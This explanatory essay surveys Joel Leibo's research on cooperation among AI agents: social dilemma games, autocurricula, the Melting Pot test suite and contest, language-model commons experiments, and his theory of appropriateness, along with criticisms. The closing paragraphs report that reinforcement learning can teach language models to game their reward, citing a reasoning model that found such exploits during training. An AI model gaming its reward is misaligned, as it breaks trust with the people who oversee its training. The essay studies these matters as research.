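# Joel Z. Leibo's influence on multi-agent and cooperative AI research, and the criticisms of it

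## Sequential social dilemmas and autocurricula, and who took them up

Joel Z. Leibo is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies how groups of artificial agents come to cooperate or fail to. He studied computational neuroscience and machine learning at MIT, interned at DeepMind in 2010 and joined full time in 2013 after finishing his doctorate. In the abstract for *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 seminar at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, he described his research programme as "reverse engineering human cooperation" to build its principles into societies of machines. He now leads DeepMind's Concordia group, according to Ryan Faulkner, one of its research engineers. The group shares its name with a library for simulating social life with language models.

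Leibo's research programme began with a class of games called sequential social dilemmas. Other researchers have taken up these games, along with the theory of autocurricula, which concerns where new challenges for learning come from, and a test suite called Melting Pot. More recent work concerns "appropriateness", meaning how well behaviour fits the norms of its context. Leibo did nearly all of this work with collaborators. Critics doubt that results from small games apply outside them, and some think the focus on groups draws attention away from the danger of a single AI system with the wrong goals.

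### The dilemma and its sequential form

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment. As each agent learns, it changes the conditions the others face, so a policy that once earned a high reward may later earn a low one.

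A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each has a reason not to. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) explains the textbook case, the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so two rational suspects each serve two years when they could have served one.

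Game theorists give the four payoffs letters: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for the "sucker" who cooperates with a defector, and T for the temptation of defecting against a cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, took over a test that Michael Macy and Andreas Flache had published in 2002. A two-player game is a social dilemma when:

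- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Their contribution was to apply the test to whole courses of behaviour. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps, together with two separate sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. The researchers draw policies from the two sets, let them play the full game against each other, and average the total rewards to get R, P, S and T. If these pass the test from some state of the game, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the researchers have to choose cut-off points for the two sets, and some policies belong to neither. Whether a given game counts therefore depends partly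 on the cut-offs they choose.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to any number of players and dropped the third condition. A player's reward when everyone cooperates must be higher than when everyone defects, and higher than when that player cooperates alone while the rest defect. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

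A five-player game illustrates a social dilemma. Each player may pay 1 into a pot, which is then doubled and split equally among all five, whether or not they paid. Every unit paid in returns 0.4 to each player, including the one who paid, so paying always costs a net 0.6.

| Others who pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My result if I pay | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| My result if I do not | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

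If all five players pay, each ends with 1, and if nobody pays, each ends with 0. The left-hand column shows fear, because a player who pays alone loses 0.6 and would do better to defect like the others. The right-hand column shows greed, because a player who defects while the other four pay gets 1.6 instead of 1. Hughes and colleagues call a plot of the two rows as lines a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

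### What space and time add

The pot game has a single move, and neither choice takes any skill to carry out. In the sequential games, agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect while also learning which earns more reward.

For the 2017 experiments, Leibo and colleagues built two games on a grid. In one, Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which reappear after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward and is useful only because it leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when they were plentiful. When the researchers computed the payoffs R, P, S and T from the learned policies, most of the cases that passed the test for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

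In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a solitary one. Increasing the extra reward for joint captures or widening the radius led to more of them. The wolves learned to cooperate in two ways. Some met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. This game, too, contained Prisoner's Dilemmas.

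The two games could have the same payoff structure, yet when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, Gathering agents became more aggressive and Wolfpack agents more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard each behavior is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, so Gathering agents used the extra capacity to defect, while Wolfpack agents used it to coordinate the hunt. A payoff matrix cannot represent that difference, which is the best argument for the new class of games.

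The argument is about models, though, and its scope is limited. The agents were simple learners, by default with two layers of 32 units, and the authors wrote that their model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, without deliberation. In their announcement of the work, they suggested more boldly that such models might help people understand and control the economy or traffic, but the two games don't test this.

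Later games added more players and a resource that can run out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) built the predecessor of Commons Harvest. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and if the players strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the round ends. For about the first 900 rounds, the agents moved at random and did well. Then they became good at harvesting, and the stock collapsed in every round. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had at first.

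The recovery, which began around round 1,500, came from agents learning to tag one another, not from restraint. Each tag removed a player for 25 steps, and the apples survived because fewer agents were harvesting them. When the researchers disabled tagging, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. Judged by total harvest alone, the agents would have seemed to be learning to share, which is a good reason for the four measures that Perolat and colleagues proposed: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

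In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018 alongside their own version of Harvest, players have to maintain a shared resource rather than avoid overusing it. Five players pick apples in an orchard that depends on a separate aquifer. Waste builds up in the water, and past a certain level no apples grow. Someone has to leave the orchard to clean the water, which earns nothing directly, while the others keep eating. In both games, players can also fine each other.

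Ordinary self-interested learners failed at both. The researchers then changed what the agents wanted, using a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, rⱼ is another player's, and N is the number of players. The α term, roughly envy, lowers an agent's utility when others are ahead of it. The β term, roughly guilt, lowers its utility when it is ahead of them. Because rewards in these games arrive at different times, the researchers compared smoothed running totals of each agent's rewards. Guilt worked best in Clean Up but needed many guilty agents. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent out of five was enough because it punished the over-harvesters. These results relied on every agent seeing every other agent's running total, and on the designers writing the social preference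 into the reward. They show that such preferences can sustain cooperation, but not how selfish learners might acquire them.

### Autocurricula

In these games, as soon as one agent learns something, the others have a new problem. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), a manifesto by Leibo, Hughes, Marc Lanctot and Thore Graepel, turned this into a proposal about intelligence in general. It begins with a person alone at a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best answer is to line the edge, and after that there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white, the game has occupied people for millennia.

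Leibo and his coauthors argue that once a single agent has mastered its environments, someone must build more, a bottleneck they call the "problem problem". Their proposed solution is an autocurriculum, a series of new challenges that arises because agents keep adapting to one another, with no designer setting the tasks. Some of these challenges come from rivals. Others arise inside a group, as when a community stops overfishing by appointing guards and then has to find someone to guard the guards.

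The manifesto contains no new experiment, and Leibo and his co-authors acknowledged that an autocurriculum may not keep producing new challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock invites paper, paper invites scissors, and scissors bring back rock, so the same three challenges recur. Cycles can also arise in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, because an old strategy can return once the agent forgets how to beat it. Successful systems therefore train against a large and varied stock of past opponents. Leibo and his co-authors suggest that long cultural memory serves the same purpose for humans. On whether autocurricula would solve the problem problem, they answered "Perhaps not" for the bare mechanism, and looked to memory to supply what it lacks.

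The best-known demonstration came six months later, from a rival laboratory. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), most of them at OpenAI, credited the term "autocurricula" to the manifesto. Their agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with one to three players a side, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders scored 1 if all of them stayed out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers scored the reverse. No agent got a reward for touching an object.

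At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. Some 75 million rounds later, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the arena. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter, using a quirk that let agents move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

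Six stages of strategy emerged from one simple rule, which is strong evidence that competition can generate new tasks for a while. It is weaker evidence of open-ended progress, since fewer stages appeared when the environment was less varied. On separate tests of skills such as navigation and construction, agents with hide-and-seek experience did better than agents starting from scratch on several tasks, but by margins the authors called "not drastic".

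Researchers still use the idea, now often with language models. *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), on generating new strategies with large pretrained models, cites the manifesto. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses "autocurricula" in its original, multi-agent sense, but elsewhere the meaning has shifted. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues use the term for a single model using its own mistakes to choose which problems to train on. They prove that this can exponentially reduce the number of worked solutions needed from a teacher, and they trace the technique to older work in learning theory. Their learner has no rival or partner, so it lacks the social interaction that defined the concept in 2019.

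Leibo himself has returned to the single-agent case. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with Leibo as last author, argues that developers train powerful systems as if the world would not change, but that deploying these systems changes how people and other systems behave and so undermines their training data. Among other remedies, the paper proposes testing AI against counterparts that adapt.

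### How the work spread

The ideas spread partly through Leibo's collaborators. Edward Hughes, first author of the 2018 paper and second author of the manifesto, is still at DeepMind, and an LSE profile credits his teams with pioneering "the paradigm of Cooperative AI". Natasha Jaques, now at both the University of Washington and DeepMind, worked with Leibo, Hughes and others on a free version of the games in 2019. The bibliography dblp lists papers by Leibo and Yali Du of King's College London on resolving social dilemmas by transferring rewards and on SocialJax, a newer suite of the same kind of game. It also lists a 2024 paper on cultural accumulation by Leibo, Hughes, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and others, which is close to a question the manifesto had left open. These collaborations are evidence of a productive network, but not that people outside it needed the ideas.

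Reuse of the games is better evidence of influence. Other groups could run the free code, and *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) cites both that code and the 2017 paper. Work on incentives has continued, for instance in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), which cites both 2017 papers.

The clearest case from outside DeepMind is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). It moves the commons problem from grid worlds to conversation. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons, but if it falls below 5 tons the fishery collapses. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Two other scenarios,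 one with sheep and one with river pollution, use the same arithmetic.

Of the fifteen models tested, all now long superseded, the best kept the resource alive for twelve months in 53% of runs. Results improved when the researchers prompted agents to ask what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Others have since built on GovSim, with a reproducibility study (2025) and, in September 2026, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*

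In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues say that they follow Perolat and colleagues, from Leibo's circle, in using several measures of a group's success, and they use the same formula for equality. They take the commons problem itself from economics and from Garrett Hardin's account of the tragedy of the commons. The borrowing went both ways. Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of GovSim's lead authors, published work on cooperation between learning agents in 2016, and Leibo and colleagues cited it in 2017. Zhijing Jin, another lead author, has since worked with Leibo and Faulkner on a 2026 paper about elected leaders among language-model agents.

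In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They grouped its problems under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and warned that the skills that help with cooperation can also be used for coercion. Allan Dafoe, a governance researcher then at Oxford, is the first of eight authors, Leibo the sixth and Graepel the last. According to GovAI, the research centre of which Dafoe is president, the paper led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was announced in May 2021 with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The foundation funds grants, fellowships and workshops. Its website lists Dafoe and Graepel among the trustees, and Leibo, Hughes and Jaques among the advisers.

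The foundation also published Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists social dilemmas as one source of conflict. Lewis Hammond led the report, and Leibo and Hughes are among its twelve major contributors, out of more than forty listed authors. According to a note in the report, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Leibo's work plainly influenced this field, but several people shaped its agenda, and others did most of the institution-building.

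### Older debts, and the trouble with counting citations

Many of the ideas that spread were older than the work of Leibo and his co-authors. Schelling had studied how individual choices add up to outcomes nobody intended, and the 2017 paper names the opening example of his *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, about where people sit in a lecture hall, as a dilemma of the kind it models. Elinor Ostrom's fieldwork on fisheries, pastures and irrigation showed that communities often do manage shared resources, through rules they make and enforce themselves. The commons games and the manifesto's account of institutions both draw on her work. In 1994, Michael Littman proposed multi-step games as a framework for several learners, and economists had already put human volunteers into video-game commons much like Harvest. Dafoe and colleagues credit Sarit Kraus with calling for the study of mixed motives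 in 1997. Leibo and his co-authors were new in using deep reinforcement learning to find the behaviour in such games, and they showed that how hard a behaviour is to learn can determine whether it appears.

This makes citation counts a poor guide. Researchers may cite the 2017 paper in place of Ostrom or Schelling, or only to identify a topic, as can happen in a survey such as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023). Baker and colleagues took the word "autocurricula", which they used in their title, from the manifesto, and they likened their way of tracking how agents handled objects to the two 2017 papers. But they placed their experiment in a line of work on self-play and simulated evolution that goes back to the early 1990s, and OpenAI had already used self-play to train agents for the video game Dota. Baker and colleagues could very probably have run the hide-and-seek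 experiment without the manifesto.

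## Melting Pot, and whether results in small games transfer

An agent that cooperates well with its training partners may have learned only how to handle those partners. Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tests trained agents alongside agents they did not train with. Their motivating example is a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road, surrounded by human drivers and rival makes, or the majority. The cars have to drive well in both cases.

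### How the test works

Each test combines a substrate, meaning the map, objects and rules of a game, with a background population, meaning a set of ready-made agents that the candidates have never met. Leibo and colleagues call the combination a scenario. A test runs as follows:

1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, on the substrate. They can use any method and a great deal of practice, but they have no access to the background population.
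2. They stop the learning, draw some players at random from the focal population, and fill the remaining places with background agents.
3. They run the game many times and average the total rewards of the focal players.

With m focal players in a scenario, the score is

R̄ = (1/m) × Σ E[Rᵢ]

where the sum covers the focal players only and E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected total reward. The researchers then rescale the scores so that the worst agent tested on a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The background agents' rewards do not count. Suppose five focal players in Clean Up, the game in which someone has to leave the orchard to clean the water, collect 100 apples each. Their score is the same whether the two strangers beside them also collect 100 or go hungry.

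In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether an established group stays cooperative when a few strangers arrive. In visitor mode, the focal players are the minority and have to fit in with the habits of a population they have never seen. Another test fills every place with copies of one focal policy to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that only picks apples can do well as a lone visitor among diligent cleaners, but a whole group of such agents soon runs out of apples. Drawing players at random also penalises rigid specialists, because a draw from a population of cleaners and pickers may contain no cleaners.

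Designers make background agents by training bots with rewards for chosen events and then linking the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning. Making a bot this way takes much less work than building a new game, so the suite could grow quickly. The 2021 version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*.

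The same shortcut limits what a score can show. Agents are tested with the map and rules they trained on, and only the other players are new, so Melting Pot measures how agents cope with unfamiliar players in a familiar environment. A policy trained on one substrate may not even run on another, because the observations and available actions can differ.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a "prosocial" one whose agents shared their rewards. In a game based on the stag hunt, where cooperating pays off only if the partner cooperates too, some prosocial agents did as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play among strangers. They had trained only with cooperators, and defectors exploited them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Training performance was a poor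 guide to how agents did with strangers, which is the best argument for having a test like Melting Pot.

### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), with Leibo as last author, reports on a public contest that Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored in 2023. The organisers wanted to promote "cooperative intelligence", an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also improve social welfare, across many environments and partners. More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part.

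Two of the contest's four substrates were Clean Up and an eight-player arena based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the third, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players prefer different colours of berry, but berries grow faster when players plant the same colour. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players earn rewards by claiming walls and can permanently eliminate one another.

During development, 73 teams submitted agents and tried them on 22 public scenarios. The organisers held back another 51 scenarios for the final. Of the 23 teams in the final ranking, 8 scored above the best baseline. The final was not fully blind, because for ten days beforehand teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and adjust their entries.

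The top entry used no learning, only a separate set of hand-written rules for each substrate. In Clean Up, its agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples. In Territory, its agents identified one another by opening with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam, and they treated any neighbour who did not perform it as an outsider. Another of the top six teams, which used learning agents, also devised a way for its players to recognise one another in that game.

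High-ranked teams often left the background agents badly off. In one recorded game of Territory, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. In a Clean Up scenario where the background agents clean when others do, focal agents started cleaning, let the background agents take over, and went back to eating apples.

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

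- Hand-coded entries overfitted to the focal players' score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between familiar and unfamiliar players, and had not allowed for people writing the rules themselves.
- Ranking teams game by game would have worked better, since the top two had excelled in a few substrates and done very badly in others. The final scenarios were also more like the practice ones than the organisers had expected.
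- Several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial strategies better than one.

The last problem was foreseeable. The organisers defined welfare as the sum of all players' rewards but ranked teams only on the focal players' rewards. In 2021 Leibo and colleagues had already proposed tracking the background agents' rewards too, as a possible indicator of how trained agents would affect people. The contest's results are weak evidence that anyone had built cooperative agents. They are much better evidence that a group's own average reward is a bad measure of cooperation. A successor contest switched to language models and the Concordia library.

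### What "transfer" covers

Other researchers have criticized small test games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls multi-agent evaluation "fragile" because a method can look strong thanks to a particular map, number of agents or random seed. It describes the simplest games as too small to support strong claims. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that structured games, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek, often leave out the complexities of real deployments. Neither passage names Melting Pot, so these criticisms apply to it only to the extent that it shares the features they describe.

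The objection that results from small games do not transfer combines three doubts. Agents that cooperate with familiar partners may fail with new ones. They may also cope with new partners but fail when the rules change. Even if they cope with both, researchers may learn little from them about anything outside a game.

Melting Pot was built to test how well agents perform with unfamiliar partners, but researchers can use its games without running that test. *CoDreamer* (2024), a paper on agents that communicate, trained and evaluated its agents on four of the suite's games and left out the scenarios with strangers. A good result "on Melting Pot" may therefore not show how well agents perform with new partners.

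### New rules

Leibo has also worked with Yali Du's group to address the doubt about rules. Their SocialJax suite made the familiar games faster to run but didn't change the rules. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026), which Leibo co-authored, extended Clean Up and Commons Harvest with maps and hidden rules that change from one episode to the next.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five hues and three shades, and dark waste takes several treatments to clear. Agents make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in a particular order. The four basic tools form 16 ordered pairs, seven of which have an effect. Assigning seven effects to 16 pairs gives 16!/9!, or 57,657,600, possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, the game shuffles the rewards for the three stages and, separately, how fast the apple grows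 back after being picked at each stage. That gives 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, possible sets of rules.

Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and agents carry short notes from one trial to the next. The researchers tested eight language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model. The agents could not talk to one another.

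Opus 5.5 did best in both games, but no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial of OpenHarvest. Knowledge of the rules does not explain the gap between models. By the last trial, agents running Opus 5.5 knew 76% of the payoffs and earned 13.5 points on average, while those running GPT-6 Sol knew 78% and earned 10.2. The other six models earned between 8.3 and 9.3. Opus 5.5 waited more often for apples to reach their most valuable stage, and at first it left more of them to regrow. From the third trial on, though, almost all of its agents, which were playing with copies of the same model, wrote in their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because others would strip the trees.

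In OpenCleanup, most teams improved after the first trial, and then cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. For some teams this was a sensible division of labour, and Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and rewards high. But GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less. One agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

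Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one game, which tested new partners and new rules together. In OpenCleanup, where one agent can clean the river for everyone, Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus 5.5 team, but Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had when playing with copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, one agent cannot stop the other four from picking the last apple. Opus 5.5 stopped limiting its harvest there, and the orchard died as fast as it had under the weaker models.

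Each model played only three seeds per game, and each seed fixed one set of rules, so a team met just three of tens of millions of possible sets. With so small a sample, the close rankings among the weaker models could easily be chance. The collapse of the orchard is a safer finding because it happened to all eight models. The novelty was also limited, since the instructions told agents that apples need a clean river and that a patch eaten bare never grows back, and hid only the details of tools, payoffs and regrowth. The study is therefore a modest test of adapting to new rules, but the failures are more telling because the agents had been warned about the basic danger.

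### One program for every agent

The contest organisers thought that hand-coding had won partly because the games' rules were easy to grasp. Language models can now write such code. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Víctor Gallego of the Spanish company Komorebi AI had a model write a Python program that controlled all ten agents in Gathering or Clean Up. The program could see the whole state of the game. The model revised its code three times, each time after receiving the results of a round of play.

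Gallego compared feedback that gave the model only the average reward with feedback that also included Perolat and colleagues' four measures, among them equality and sustainability. In Clean Up, the fuller feedback raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gathering it made little difference. Gallego argues that a low reward in Clean Up can mean either too few cleaners or too many, and the average reward alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners, and equality is low when there are too many.

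The follow-up, Gallego's *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), put a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, in charge of the whole process. The agent rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper code that the program-writing model received, and kept the changes that increased a chosen measure, either the group's total reward or the reward of the worst-off agent. The table gives averages for Clean Up.

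| Model writing the program | Goal | Group reward per step | Equality (1 = equal) | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, protecting the worst-off agent barely reduced the group's total reward. All four runs with that goal produced an explicit fairness rule. In three of them, agents took turns cleaning on a timetable, and in the fourth the whole group switched together between cleaning and picking. None of the four runs that aimed at total reward produced such a rule, and some of their agents cleaned permanently.

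These solutions are good, but they solve a different problem. Gallego points out that a single program controlling every agent removes the original dilemma, because no agent decides for itself whether to defect. The remaining task is scheduling. Gallego also warns that the solutions suit gridworlds, since they divide the map by walking distance and rotate duties by agent number. Whether they would work in continuous or partly hidden settings is an open question. In OpenSocialJax, by contrast, every agent made its own choices. Comparing the two projects suggests that in Clean Up, getting separate agents to keep to a plan is harder than finding one. This evidence is only tentative, because the projects used different models and different versions of the game.

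### People in the same game

The doubt about whether results transfer to the world outside the games is the hardest to answer with more games. The best reply is that the games are models for understanding how people cooperate, and need not prepare agents for deployment. A model of this kind has to match human behaviour, and one experiment has checked whether it does. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first reported the experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Leibo is an author of both papers.

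The researchers recruited 120 people from a participant pool at University College London, with an average age of 21.5, and had them play Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in which every player had a distinct colour and could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In another seven rounds, the other players all looked alike and nobody could see anyone else's contribution. People cleaned more, and earned more, when others could identify them. They took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories.

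The researchers then trained 120 agents with a concern for reputation. On top of its apples, each agent received an internal reward:

rᵢ = −α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. The α term penalises cleaning less than the others, and the β term penalises cleaning more. With α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, cleaning less was penalised about fifteen times as heavily as cleaning more. Like the people, the agents cleaned more when they were identifiable, and they took turns.

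The first of these matches, the drop in cleaning under anonymity, was almost bound to occur. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the agents' information about one another's cleaning, so concern for reputation could have little effect. Turn-taking is better evidence, since the agents were not specifically rewarded for it. But Hughes and colleagues themselves suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover in this game than dividing up the river. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, a player there soon sees the apples thin out, whereas five players wandering at random will hardly ever keep to five separate stretches of river. People and agents may therefore have reached the same solution because of the map. The settings also differed, with faster-growing apples and rounds twice as long for the human players.

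Human behaviour in the experiment could count as evidence against a theory. According to Hughes and colleagues, earlier explanations of cooperation in Clean Up, including the envy and guilt of the 2018 paper, do not predict that anonymity should matter, because they depend on how much others earn, not on who those others are. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation, and they acknowledge that their agents needed to be told which behaviour counts as a contribution, which human groups often have to work out or argue over.

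This supports using Clean Up to model how people behave in that game. Showing that it also describes a fishery or an irrigation system would require data from those systems. The reply also does not cover all of Leibo's programme. Melting Pot's opening example was a fleet of self-driving cars, and Leibo and colleagues suggested using its scores to assess agents for practical applications. For that purpose the games do serve as rehearsals, and validating them would require comparing agents' scores with their behaviour once deployed. Neither the contest nor the human experiment provides that comparison.

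## Appropriateness, and whether it overlooks a single misaligned AI

In these models of Clean Up, researchers wrote guilt, envy or concern for reputation into the agents' rewards. Leibo's theory of appropriateness, or how well behaviour fits the norms of its context, is meant to explain where such concerns come from. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) presented the theory as both an account of human behaviour and a guide for AI. A second paper, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, March 2026), set the account of human behaviour against rational-choice theories, in which people list their options, estimate the consequences and pick the option they value most. Those theories need a modeller to specify in advance what people value. The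 2026 paper counts Hughes and colleagues' work on inequity aversion and reputation among these theories, so Leibo is arguing partly against his own earlier models.

### Completing the pattern

The theory treats a person's mind as if it contained a language model, as do the group's Concordia simulations. The model predicts what comes next from the current situation and the person's memories, and the prediction becomes behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. In effect, people answer a question that the group takes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

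In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, Leibo gave the example of someone who grew up hearing rock at home, went to rock concerts with friends and rarely heard classical music. When the question "What kind of person am I?" comes up, these memories make "someone who likes rock" a likely answer. That answer becomes part of the context for the next question, what to listen to, and makes rock the likely choice. The taste comes from the person's social life and past behaviour, and the modeller never has to assign it a numerical value.

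Norms depend on conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour is a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. If people at a bus stop queue only because people there always have, queueing is a convention. It becomes a norm once people customarily scold anyone who pushes in. People can reason about explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, but they follow implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation, without being able to state a precise rule.

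Leibo and colleagues use these ideas to explain five observations: norms vary with context, much of their content is arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and sanctions maintain them. They accept that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts, but they consider theirs simpler because it needs no scale of rewards.

That is debatable. A rational-choice modeller has to choose a few numbers, often with little evidence, whereas this theory starts with a network already trained on a vast amount of human culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that starting there means they can explain less about how culture began. If both theories fit the same observations, those observations can't show that people actually work by completing patterns. Leibo and colleagues accept this in the 2024 paper, where they judge a theory by its usefulness and do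 not claim to describe what humans "really are".

### From alignment to living together

AI researchers usually discuss safety in terms of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Leibo and colleagues argued in 2024 that the concept dates from a time when researchers expected reinforcement learning to produce powerful AI with alien goals. They cite a 2016 paper on AI safety that describes a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but set stray phones aside. Writing a reward that captured the difference looked hard. A language model can already make this distinction, and a user can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. In their view, such systems fail more by departing from the role they are supposed to play.

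This argument is weaker now in one respect, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily on top of language models, and it can teach a model to game its reward even when the model understands what people want. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model had discovered two ways to do this during training, affecting nearly all of its training environments.

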